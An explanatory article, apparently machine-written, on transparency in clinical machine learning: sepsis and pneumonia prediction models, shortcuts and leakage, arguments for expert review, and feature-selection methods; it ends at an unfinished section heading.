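# Transparency in clinical machine learning and expert checking of automatically selected features

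## Clinical prediction models and why some are called black boxes

A clinical prediction model is a program that takes facts about a patient and returns an estimate, usually of how likely the patient is to have a disease or to suffer an event such as a fracture or death. It is a kind of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information to help with decisions. Doctors used simple versions on paper long before hospital wards had computers, adding up points for factors such as age and blood pressure. Most newer models come from machine learning, in which an algorithm uses the records of many past patients to find the combination of facts that best predicts what happened to them. The algorithm often also selects which facts to use, so the clinician who receives the estimate may be unable to tell what it is based on.

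Clinical prediction models are now common in US hospitals. Hospitals there use predictive AI most often to predict the course or risks of inpatients, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology policy. In 2024, 71% of the hospitals ASTP surveyed had predictive AI in their electronic records, up from 66% the year before. Hospitals also use image models, which mark possible disease on X-rays and scans, and generative models, which produce text. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI in their record systems in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Figures for 2026 are less specific. In a survey of executives at 120 health systems, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, 75% were using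 at least one AI application of any sort, up from 59% in 2025.

### From a patient's record to a score

Mrs. Berg, an invented patient aged 71, arrives in an emergency department confused and coughing. Staff worry that she has sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and becomes more deadly the longer treatment is delayed. Within half an hour, her electronic record holds a temperature of 38.6 °C, a pulse of 112, a low blood pressure and some blood results, along with older entries about diabetes and two earlier admissions.

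The Epic Sepsis Model, from the American records company Epic Systems, is a convenient example because hundreds of hospitals use it and several groups have tested it. Each piece of information that such a model uses is called a feature. The features of its second version cover age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments, medication, procedures and earlier use of care, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). The developers narrowed 900 candidate variables to 66 features, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). This narrowing is called feature selection, the step in which an algorithm decides which of the available features a model will use.

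The developers also needed a label, which is the outcome the model should predict, as recorded in the training data. Sepsis is hard to label because no single test can establish who has it. Epic used a rule called Sepsis-3. In the form that Tuttle and colleagues applied, a patient has sepsis once staff have ordered antibiotics and a culture of some body fluid, and the patient's score on a quick bedside scale of organ dysfunction has risen by at least two points. The label therefore depends partly on what doctors did, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that such a rule misses any septic patient whom staff did not culture and treat. Other official definitions produce different counts. In the same 198,494 hospital visits, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under Sepsis-3, 3,881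 under a public-health definition and 2,366 under the one used for US quality reporting.

Dutta's team trained a local copy of the model on about 250,000 past visits using gradient boosting, a method that builds a series of decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions (is the pulse above 110? is the patient over 65?) that ends in a number. The algorithm picks the questions that best separate past patients with the label from those without it, then keeps adding trees to correct the remaining errors. A new patient's score comes from the sum of the numbers from all the trees.

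Every 15 minutes the model gives Mrs. Berg a new score between 0 and 100. The score only ranks patients by risk, so a 31 doesn't mean she has a 31% chance of sepsis. Someone has to choose the cut-off that triggers an alert, and the right cut-off varies widely. To catch 60% of cases, Wong and colleagues needed a cut-off of 14 at one health system and 37 at another. Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation. If her hospital uses that cut-off, a score of 31 triggers an alert to her doctor.

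Tuttle and colleagues examined 31,951 stays in a Massachusetts hospital network where the model was running without showing its scores to staff. At a cut-off of 25, the alert caught 62% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity), and 87.6% of patients without sepsis correctly got no alert (its specificity). Only 3.3% of the stays involved sepsis. In 1,000 such stays, about 33 patients have sepsis and the alert catches 20 of them, but it also goes off for about 120 of the other 967. About six in seven alerts like Mrs. Berg's are therefore false.

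Researchers usually summarize a model's performance with the AUC, which does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here the AUC was 0.86 when the team used the highest score from each stay. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

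### Complexity, secrecy and features without names

Given these odds, Mrs. Berg's doctor would like to know what raised the score. A model is called a black box when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, which can happen for three reasons.

One familiar reason for calling a model a black box is its complexity. The first version of the Epic model was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anyone with the weights could redo Mrs. Berg's sum by hand. The second version uses many decision trees, and the effect of her pulse depends on which branch her age and blood results put her on in each tree. A computer can print every step, but there are too many for a person to keep in mind. Deep neural networks, which have millions of learned parameters, are even harder to follow.

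Extra complexity may not always improve predictions much. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction*, a study of 3.5 million Swedish adults, started from 139,980 variables. Its best model used 2,500 of them and reached an AUC of 0.89 for fractures within a year. A version with 35 variables reached 0.88, and an older regression method did about as well as the neural network. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.953 for an earlier sepsis model with just five features, all of which a doctor could check at the bedside: blood pressure, temperature, age, heart rate and white blood cell count. That AUC is not directly comparable with Epic's, because the researchers confirmed their cases by reading charts and studied only emergency patients.

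Commercial secrecy is a largely separate source of opacity, which a model's owner could end at any time by publishing the details. Epic's first version was simple enough to read, but it was proprietary, so outsiders could not just look up the weights. Dutta and colleagues note that full details of the second version's development are available to the vendor's customers, which helps a hospital that has bought it but does little for an outside researcher or a patient. The arrangement is common. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, 80% of US hospitals with predictive models used ones from their records vendor.

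Publishing would not help much with the remaining kind of black box, in which the features have no human names. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, fed hip X-rays to a neural network that turned each image into 2,048 numbers. Those numbers are the features, and none of them has a description such as "break in the neck of the femur". Language models similarly turn text into long lists of numbers. A clinician shown such a list would find nothing to agree or disagree with. The only way to interpret the numbers is to find out what they correlate with. In the hip study, the largest source of variation between the images was the scanner that took them.

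### Two kinds of transparency

People who ask for transparency may want to see how a model works, including which features it uses and how strongly and in which direction each one affects the prediction. Or they may want to see how its makers built and tested it, including whose records they used, what they counted as the outcome, which patients they left out, and how often and where the model was wrong. The terms have no settled definitions. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, use "transparency" for a model's structure, training data, population coverage and performance, "interpretability" for how the whole model behaves, and "explainability" for the reasons behind one prediction.

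A model can have either kind of transparency without the other. A fair amount of public evidence now shows how the second Epic model performs in several hospital systems, but a doctor on the ward cannot trace a single score through its trees. A short equation printed in a journal can be easy to follow yet poorly documented if nobody reports which patients it came from. A readable model can also be wrong. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, observe that a simple regression may rest on spurious predictors, while researchers can still probe an opaque network by changing its inputs. For example, they could test whether Mrs. Berg's score would drop if her lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) were lower. Post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, are meant to answer such questions. The best-known kind uses Shapley values, which assign each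 feature a share of a prediction.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Much of the interest in a model's features comes from three faults that can sit behind an excellent test result.

A confounder affects both a feature and the outcome, which creates a misleading link between them. For example, a fall makes a broken hip more likely, and it may also affect which department X-rays the patient, how urgently and on which machine. The machine leaves traces in the image, so those traces become associated with fractures although they have nothing to do with bone. A model by Badgeley and colleagues detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When they chose test patients so that those with and without fractures were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also balanced hospital factors such as the scanner, it dropped to 0.52, which is close to chance.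 Another group's hip model kept an AUC of 0.99 when its test patients were balanced in the same way, although there were fewer factors to balance.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease. The standard example is pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which shows on the X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a model whose AUC for this condition was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The patients without a drain are the ones who still need treatment. The problem persists in more recent models. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, deliberately trained a network on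 images in which drain and disease mostly went together. Its AUC was 0.995 on test images where they also went together but 0.23, far below chance, on those where they did not, because the network mostly ranked images by whether they showed a drain. Their classifiers built on large pretrained image models did better overall but still showed the bias.

Leakage occurs when a model uses information that would not yet exist when the prediction is needed, or that already contains the answer. For example, hospitals finalise their diagnosis codes for billing after the patient has left. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on these codes alone and predicted death in hospital with an AUC of about 0.97. The codes for brain death and palliative care encounters were among the strongest predictors. Of 92 published models that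 predicted an outcome within the same hospital stay, 37 used such codes.

Leakage can be subtler when the information is available at the time of prediction. If Mrs. Berg's doctor orders antibiotics and the score then jumps, the doctor learns nothing new from the jump. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the first Epic model had an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole stay, 0.62 when they stopped at the point where patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47 when they stopped at the first sign that clinicians had begun to act. Some of that drop may be because records contain less information early in a stay. The second version performed much better on a similar check, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

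A good test result does not rule these faults out because the test patients normally come from the same source as the training patients. Their X-rays show the same drains and their records carry the same late codes, so a model that depends on them scores well on both groups. External validation (testing on patients from another hospital or a later period) catches a fault only if the misleading pattern is different there. A quirk of one scanner probably will be, but chest drains go with pneumothorax everywhere. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small text-only language model was trained on the questions from a large chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat every leading image-reading model tested, and it beat radiologists by more than ten per cent on average. It could use only the wording of the questions and the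 patterns in how people had built the test.

### Checking a model and checking one recommendation

Expert verification is a structured review in which clinicians check whether the features a model relies on, and the way it uses them, make medical sense. The reviewers can spend weeks on this before the model is released. They look at the model across thousands of patients and ask whether each feature belongs in it, whether staff will know the feature's value in time, and whether predicted risk moves in a plausible direction as that value rises. If any answer is no, the developers can remove the feature, retrain the model or abandon it.

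Mrs. Berg's doctor has a few minutes to answer a narrower question, whether to act on her score. Mangalam and Kiyono illustrate the difficulty with an alert that gives a 73% probability of sepsis for a patient who looks stable. The model may have picked up an early drift in the vital signs, or the patient's medication list may merely resemble those of past septic patients, and the score would be the same in either case. The doctor can overrule the alert but cannot repair the model. But the doctor also knows things about Mrs. Berg that no review panel could. If she took a beta-blocker, a heart drug that slows the pulse, an infection might leave her pulse at 80. Her heart rate would then be misleading, even though heart rate is a sensible feature for a sepsis model.

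A model can also be right for the wrong reason, and checking cases one at a time will not reveal it. When an X-ray shows both a chest drain and a pneumothorax and the model gives it a high score, the person checking sees a correct answer, even if the model detected only the drain. In the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist found this problem by reviewing the model's errors as a group and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain.

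## Why clinicians ask to see what a model relies on

Like the doctor who receives a score and the panel that reviews the model, the hospital and the patient may want to see what the model relies on. If a decision goes wrong, the hospital will want to show what its staff based it on. A patient such as Mrs. Berg may want to know why she is getting antibiotics.

Each purpose requires a different check. The doctor needs only the few values behind today's score, while the panel needs the whole list of features and the direction of their effects. Records of how the developers tested the model, and for what use, may matter more to the hospital than any single feature. The patient needs to know what outcome the model predicts and what the other options are.

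Some faults do not show in a model's features. Mangalam and Kiyono describe a widely used risk algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used the cost of patients' care as a measure of how much care they needed. The mistake was in the label, so every feature could have been medically sensible, and a panel that checked only the features would have had no reason to object.

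### The asthma rule

The best-known case for looking inside a model comes from a US project of the mid-1990s that examined whether machine learning could help doctors decide which patients with pneumonia to admit. One motive was to save money, since in 1994 a hospital stay for pneumonia cost about $7,500 and treatment at home cost at most about $420 (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*). Low-risk patients could take antibiotics at home, where they would also avoid hospital infections. The project therefore needed a model that could distinguish low-risk patients from high-risk ones.

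*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. From more than 250 available variables, clinical experts had selected 46 that they knew or suspected were linked with death from pneumonia. They reasonably included asthma. All the patients had been in hospital, so the data contained no outcomes for people who stay at home.

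One of the methods in the project was a rule learner, which produces statements of the form "if the patient has this, predict that". Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that it produced the surprising rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The team asked the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and staff treat them as high-risk patients, often sending them straight to intensive care. This early attention and treatment works so well that they die less often than other pneumonia patients.

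So the rule described the data correctly. The faster care was a result of the asthma, not a cause of it, so it does not fit the definition of a confounder. The rule was dangerous because the plan was to send low-risk patients home, and a patient with asthma who went home would lose the care that had made the risk low. Caruana points out that an insurer setting money aside for future claims would want the model to include this pattern. The same model can be right for one use and wrong for another, and no one can tell from the model alone which use is intended.

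The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but nobody could interpret it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) says the network had certainly learned the same pattern as the rule learner, that asthma lowered a patient's risk, although this was an inference from the rule learner and not a demonstrated result. Testing would not have exposed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had also received fast care and survived, so ranking them as low-risk would have improved the network's AUC. The team knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without the asthma feature, but shelved the network because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also get especially quick treatment, for example, and the network's predictions might then have supported sending them home as well. The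 team preferred models they could interpret, such as logistic regression. That model had also given asthma a negative weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

The worry about other patterns was justified. When Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer kind of readable model, one with a separate graph for each feature, they found the asthma effect again, and also that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected the same explanation and recommended further investigation. Nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern for some twenty years because the rule learner had produced no rule about it.

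The team could have chosen a readable model and given up less accuracy than the comparison in Caruana and colleagues' paper suggests. That paper cites an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.77 for logistic regression on a second, smaller set of patients. In the 2005 paper on those patients, Cooper and colleagues report 0.863 for the network and 0.851 for the rule learner, a gap small enough to be chance. Logistic regression had also reached 0.829 when they trained it on half as many patients, which suggests that something went wrong in its final version.

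The same paper also shows that reading one model may not reveal the problems in another. From these patients' data, the rule learner produced 35 rules using 22 variables, which did not include asthma. A clinician could have read all 35 rules without finding the asthma problem, while the neural network took all 196 variables as inputs, including asthma.

Cooper and colleagues also estimated how much money the network could save. It would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, while doctors had sent home 280. Five of the 394 died or had a serious complication (1.3%), compared with five of the 280 (1.8%). The change would have saved about $1.5 billion a year across the country's emergency departments. But 132 of the 394 had been admitted to hospital, and the estimate assumes that they would have done as well at home. The paper acknowledges this assumption and defends it by arguing that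 these patients were at very low risk. The asthma rule shows how that defence can fail, since a patient's risk may be low only because of hospital treatment.

### Safety: looking for errors

The pneumonia case is the main support for a safety argument with three premises. Models pick up patterns that would mislead doctors in practice. Tests on similar patients do not expose these patterns. Clinicians can recognise at least some of them when they see what the model relies on. If all three premises are true, clinicians should check what a model relies on before a hospital uses it.

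The chest drains and scanner traces make the first two premises hard to dispute. The third is weaker than the asthma story makes it seem. The asthma rule was easy to catch because it contradicted what every doctor believes, and Caruana remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question it. A false pattern that agrees with medical opinion would attract no attention. The experts who chose the 46 variables had rightly approved asthma as a feature. Only the direction of its effect revealed the problem, so reviewers who checked only the feature names would have passed this model.

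Clinicians can also find an explanation for almost any pattern in a model. In the newer pneumonia model, predicted risk jumps at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may change people's activity and insurance at about 65, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. They add that the second jump may be an accident of the data. The models had no information about who had received which treatment, so the doctors' explanation of the asthma rule was also an educated guess, although a good one.

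From the rule, the team could identify a specific group of patients to protect. A careful reader of the study's methods could have recognised the general danger without seeing any rules, because all the patients had been in hospital and the data could not show what would happen to anyone at home. That is a fair argument for good documentation, but this limitation applies equally to every patient, so the team could not have used it to work out whom to protect.

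The safety argument does not rule out neural networks either, since people can probe a model that they cannot read. The pneumonia team could have taken each test patient without asthma, changed that one entry to "yes" and checked whether the predicted risk fell. Repeating this for all 46 features would have taken little work, though checking all 1,035 pairs would have taken longer, and some of the altered patients would have been medically odd. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) credits the discovery to the readability of the rules, and nobody did think to ask about asthma before seeing one. A systematic search does not require anyone to have the right suspicion, but it does require features with names, which the numbers that a network computes from an X-ray lack.

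### Trust: does a doctor need reasons or a track record?

Doctors make avoidable mistakes when they follow a bad model or ignore a good one, so they should rely on a model to the extent that it is reliable. According to the argument from trust, doctors therefore need to see what a model's score is based on, because they cannot otherwise judge how reliable it is for a particular patient.

Opponents dispute the second premise, often by pointing to ordinary medicine. Doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism isn't settled. They trust these drugs because trials and experience show that they help. Confident theories have also done harm. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from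 returning, until trials showed that smaller operations worked as well. Opponents conclude that a hospital should measure how accurate a model is at the exact task it will perform, and that choosing a less accurate model because people can read it would lead to more deaths.

This serious objection defeats any demand that a model's makers explain the biology behind every feature, but it is a weaker argument against asking to see the features. Doctors know when they are prescribing lithium, even though they do not know why it works. Lithium tablets are also the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on how local staff record and treat their patients. For example, the right cut-off for the sepsis model differed widely between health systems.

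The comparison with drugs also depends heavily on trials, which many models never undergo. Mangalam and Kiyono note that US regulators have cleared many algorithmic devices based on past records from a single site. But Cooper and colleagues cite a trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which some clinicians saw the output of a model predicting death. Those clinicians used fewer hospital resources, with no harm to patients' well-being. Such a trial can reveal a fault like the asthma rule, but only after some patients have been harmed.

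Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a more developed case for trust without explanation. Their position, computational reliabilism, is that a person may justifiably believe a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow the process. In their example, staff may believe that the chemotherapy dose a system calculates is right because the system is reliable. To establish reliability, developers can check the program against known solutions and experimental data, test whether its results hold when its assumptions change, look at the past successes and failures of similar systems, and ask experts to judge it.

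The pneumonia network is a good test of this position. It predicted death accurately in patients it had never seen, so a doctor could justifiably have believed its low risk estimate for a patient with asthma as a forecast of how such patients fare under the usual care. But it would still have been a mistake to send the patient home because of that forecast.

Durán and Jongsma's view allows for this, because they hold that a justified belief in a result does not yet justify acting on it. They attribute this gap mainly to values and risks. In the pneumonia case, the gap arose because the doctor needed to know something other than what the model predicted. No one can detect that from a track record alone; someone has to know what the model has learned, or at least exactly what its data can support.

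Their position is also less opposed to transparency than it first appears. They write that reliabilism does not require transparency, yet they later list it among the things that can show a system to be reliable, and even call it necessary though not sufficient. Their fourth kind of evidence, expert judgement, also supports transparency, because an expert asked to vouch for a model would want something to look at besides its AUC.

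### Accountability: who answers for the decision?

Doctors are accountable for how they treat patients. According to the argument from accountability, this requires them to give reasons for their decisions, and a model's score counts as a reason only if the doctor can say what it is based on. A doctor who cannot do so should either disregard the score or be free of blame for following it.

Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already take responsibility for tools they cannot explain. Few doctors could fully describe how an MRI scanner turns magnetic signals into a picture, but doctors still answer for the mistakes they make with it. People are also poor at explaining their own decisions, and colleagues usually accept the explanation a doctor puts together afterwards. It would therefore be odd to hold software to a stricter standard.

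A risk score is more like a blood test than a scan. A scanner produces a picture for a radiologist to judge, whereas a risk score arrives with much of the judging already done. Mrs. Berg's doctor may not know how the laboratory's analyser measures lactate, but does know what lactate is, what range is normal and what can raise it in someone without sepsis. Using a score in the same way would require much less than full transparency, but more than an accuracy figure. The doctor would have to know what outcome the score predicts, roughly which features go into it and when those features mislead.

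Even a perfectly transparent model would supply only some of the grounds for a treatment decision. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once as a precaution. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also as a precaution, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never have become ill. Both groups accept the prediction, but each has to defend how it weighed the two risks, and a list of features would not justify that judgment.

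Accountability for the model itself falls more naturally on the people who built it and approved it for use, because they had time and data to examine it that a doctor on a night shift does not have. The law may divide the blame differently.

### The patient's claim to reasons

*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* assesses explainability using four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Patients' claim to an explanation rests mostly on autonomy. They are entitled to accept or refuse treatment according to their own values, and they cannot do this well without knowing why a doctor recommends it. If a model's output is an important part of the reason, the basis for that output seems to be part of the reason too.

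The usual worry is about a system that ranks treatments by how long patients survive. A patient who cares more about avoiding pain than living longer would get advice based on someone else's priorities. Durán and Jongsma answer that the problem is a lack of choice. They argue that patients can choose a treatment without knowing how the algorithm produced its list, as long as the list includes several suitable treatments and the doctor can explain the risks and side effects of each.

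That answer works for choices between treatments, provided that someone tells the patient what the ranking is for. Patients can hardly object to a system that maximises survival if they don't know that it does. The makers can state the model's purpose in one sentence, whether or not anyone can follow the calculation.

Patients also have a more practical reason to ask about features, because they sometimes know that their records are wrong. Suppose a clerk copied a diabetes entry into Mrs. Berg's record from another patient's file. If she hears that diabetes raised her score, she can correct the mistake, which testing the model on other patients would not find. To catch such an error, she needs only a plain-language explanation of the few entries that mattered in her case, but it must be true of the model that produced her score.

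### Explaining a black box or replacing it

A post-hoc explanation gives the doctor a list of reasons for a model's score while letting the hospital keep its accurate black box. Critics object that the reasons come from a second method that only approximates the model, so they may have played little part in the score. A neat chart of them can then make doctors more confident without making them better informed.

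Durán and Jongsma describe a logical problem with using one algorithm to explain another. Suppose one algorithm classifies moles, and a second gives a mole's size, shape and colour as the reasons for the answer "melanoma". To learn anything from this explanation, the user must already believe that the second algorithm describes the first correctly. But the second may have left out important variables or grouped cases in a misleading way, so the user needs a reason to trust it before using it to decide whether to trust the classifier.

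The objection is right about explanations that people take on faith, but it is less damaging if someone checks them. If an explainer attributes a diagnosis to colour, a developer can alter the colour in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. Mangalam and Kiyono defend this kind of local probing for models that nobody can understand as a whole. It involves finding which features drove one prediction, then judging whether they are clinically plausible. A doctor with a few minutes cannot do this, so the developers have to do it beforehand. Experiments are needed to determine whether the resulting explanations help doctors notice a faulty model.

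In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew the stricter conclusion that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start. The model is then its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does. Durán and Jongsma object that building only interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of using AI. The pneumonia data give Rudin some support, since the newer readable model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, a black-box method that combines many decision trees. But those data were a table of 46 named facts. Rudin's demand is much harder to meet for X-rays, where a readable model would first need features that a radiologist could name.

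A hospital may have to choose between a model that clinicians can understand and a black box that performs better. Mangalam and Kiyono imagine two models that warn of cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five measurements with a clear physiological rationale and predicts 75 of every 100 arrests. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that nobody can follow and predicts 85.

They reply first that such gaps often arise because little effort has gone into the readable model. They also argue that a hospital using the opaque model should probe it thoroughly by changing its inputs, studying its errors and testing it on subgroups of patients. They add that urgency is a poor excuse when there are decades of physiological research to build on. They would accept an opaque model if serious attempts at a readable one had failed, researchers had probed the opaque one well and the gain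 were substantial.

This puts the burden of proof on supporters of the opaque model, which seems reasonable where a readable model performs almost as well. But the first reply is a prediction, and the pneumonia study supports it for only one kind of data. If the gap of ten patients in a hundred persists, each year spent improving the readable model also leaves patients with the less accurate one. The case for waiting is strongest when the opaque model's advantage comes only from old records, because part of that advantage may come from patterns like the asthma rule.

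Mangalam and Kiyono value readable models mainly because they want to defend mechanistic reasoning, which means asking whether a pattern reflects a real process in the body. They argue that when a readable model fails in a new hospital, people can look for the assumption that failed and correct it, whereas they can only replace an opaque model and start again.

A readable formula can still mislead, as with the correction of the QT interval, a part of the heart's electrical cycle that signals a risk of dangerous rhythms when it is too long. The interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so ECG machines correct it for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, and Fridericia's divides it by the cube root. If a man's heart rate is 100, with 0.6 seconds between beats, and his measured interval is 360 milliseconds, Bazett's formula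 gives 465 milliseconds and Fridericia's gives 427. Under a common limit of 450 for men, his interval is abnormal by Bazett's formula but not by Fridericia's. A medical student could understand either formula in minutes, yet many clinicians accept the machine's number without knowing which one it used.

### What clinicians say they want

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 about decision support systems with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians were more interested in what to do with an output, whether it was relevant to their patients and how it fitted into their work. The clinicians' needs varied with their roles, and they valued a system for telling them something new about a case. Some formed their own sense of a system by trying it out.

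The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, and expected someone else to have examined the model already. But they reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with an uncertain or wrong output, and were not sure whom to turn to when the model failed. This is a problem for the argument from accountability, in which a doctor personally examines the grounds for each score.

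Sixteen people in one country cannot show how common these views are, and a preference for practical guidance does not prove that the technical details are unimportant. A busy doctor could follow the instruction "Do not use this score to send a patient with asthma home" without knowing anything about rule learners or neural networks, but someone had to see how the model treated asthma before anyone could write that instruction.

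## Selecting features automatically and checking that the selection is stable

In the pneumonia project, clinical experts chose the 46 variables. Developers of newer models often start with far more candidates, such as the 900 for the second Epic model, and let an algorithm choose among them. A panel of clinicians then reviews the selected features, but some may have been selected only because of which patients happened to be in the data. The panel may not notice that a slightly different group of patients from the same hospital would have led to different features. Developers should therefore measure how stable the selection is before they show it to anyone.

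Nobody can try every combination of features, since even 46 features can form about 70 trillion sets. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) sorts the practical methods into filters, wrappers and embedded methods.

### Filters

A filter scores each feature against the label before anyone trains a model, and keeps the features with the best scores. A common score is the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For a feature X and a label Y, it is the covariance of X and Y divided by the square root of var(X) × var(Y). Developers usually rank features by its square, so a feature that lowers risk counts as much as one that raises it.

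Filters are fast because they need only one calculation per feature. They are also less likely than more elaborate methods to select features based on noise, and their results do not depend on which kind of model developers train afterwards. But correlation misses relationships that are not straight lines. For example, both a fever and an unusually low temperature can be signs of sepsis. Other scores, such as mutual information, can detect these relationships but are harder to estimate.

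A bigger weakness is that a filter evaluates each feature separately. Whether a patient takes a beta-blocker may not help much to predict sepsis on its own, so a filter would probably drop it, although it changes how a pulse of 80 should be interpreted. Guyon and Elisseeff construct an example in which two features are each useless alone but together easily separate two groups of cases.

Filters also tend to keep features that duplicate one another, so developers often add a step to remove the duplicates. *Estimation of pulmonary function from time‐resolved dynamic chest radiography using machine learning* filtered out redundant image features with a correlation limit of 0.80. To predict lung function, it then kept only features whose correlation with the measured value was above 0.20 and passed these to an embedded method.

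### Wrappers

A wrapper trains the model on different sets of features and compares the results. It works with any learning algorithm and assesses features in combination, so it could reveal that beta-blockers matter once pulse is in the model. However, it needs a lot of computation.

Recursive feature elimination is a popular way to limit the search. Developers train a model on all the features, discard the one with the smallest weight, retrain on the rest, and repeat until they reach a chosen number or the predictions get worse. They retrain each time because a feature's weight depends on which others are present. They never bring back a discarded feature, even if it would have become useful later. Guyon and Elisseeff discuss the method alongside embedded methods because the ranking comes from the trained model's weights, but many later writers call it a wrapper.

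*Feature Selection with the Boruta Package* (Kursa and Rudnicki, 2010) introduced Boruta, which looks for every feature that carries any information about the outcome, whereas most methods look for a small set that predicts well. Boruta copies each feature and shuffles the copy's values among the patients, which destroys any link with the outcome. It then trains a random forest on the real features and the shuffled copies together. To measure a feature's importance, it scrambles that feature's values and records how much accuracy the forest loses. It then checks whether each real feature is more important than the best shuffled copy. After many rounds with fresh shuffles, Boruta keeps the features that pass this check significantly more often than expected by chance and rejects those that pass significantly less often.

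Kursa and Rudnicki tested Boruta on an artificial dataset with 500 features, of which 480 were noise. Five of the other 20 held the original information, and 15 were mixtures of those five. Boruta confirmed 20 features and rejected 480. A method that selects the smallest adequate set could have stopped at about five, which would be enough for prediction, but a panel reviewing the selection would not see the other 15.

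Any method that searches hard enough can find patterns in noise. Kursa and Rudnicki cite earlier work in which feature selection produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on its training data, although none of its features contained any information. Developers therefore have to set the test patients aside before they select features, not just before they train the final model.

### Embedded methods and the lasso

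Embedded methods select features as part of training. The decision trees in the second Epic model do this, since a feature that the algorithm never uses in a question has no effect on the score. Embedded methods are usually faster than wrappers because they don't retrain the model for every set of features, but each works only with a particular kind of model.

The best-known embedded method is the lasso, which Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, proposed for regression. In logistic regression, it chooses the weights β₁ to βₚ, and a constant β₀, that maximise

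ℓ(β₀, β) − λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₚ|)

The first term, the log-likelihood, measures how well the predictions fit what happened to past patients. The second term penalizes the size of the weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers usually choose λ by testing several values on patients held back from training. Before fitting the model, they also put all the features on a common scale, because otherwise the penalty would depend on the units of measurement.

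The lasso sets some weights to exactly zero because its penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is. Moving a weight from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01λ to the penalty, the same as moving it from 1 to 1.01. A feature therefore gets a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit by more than λ per unit of weight. Ridge regression, an older method, penalises the squares of the weights instead. A weight of 0.01 then adds only 0.0001λ, so even a nearly useless feature keeps a tiny weight.

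Suppose two uncorrelated features in a linear regression would have weights of 0.9 and 0.2 without a penalty, and λ is 0.3. The lasso subtracts 0.3 from each weight and stops at zero, which leaves 0.6 and 0. Ridge regression divides both weights by 1.6, which leaves about 0.56 and 0.13, so only the lasso removes a feature. The lasso penalty can also select whole rules, as it does in RuleFit.

### Urea or creatinine

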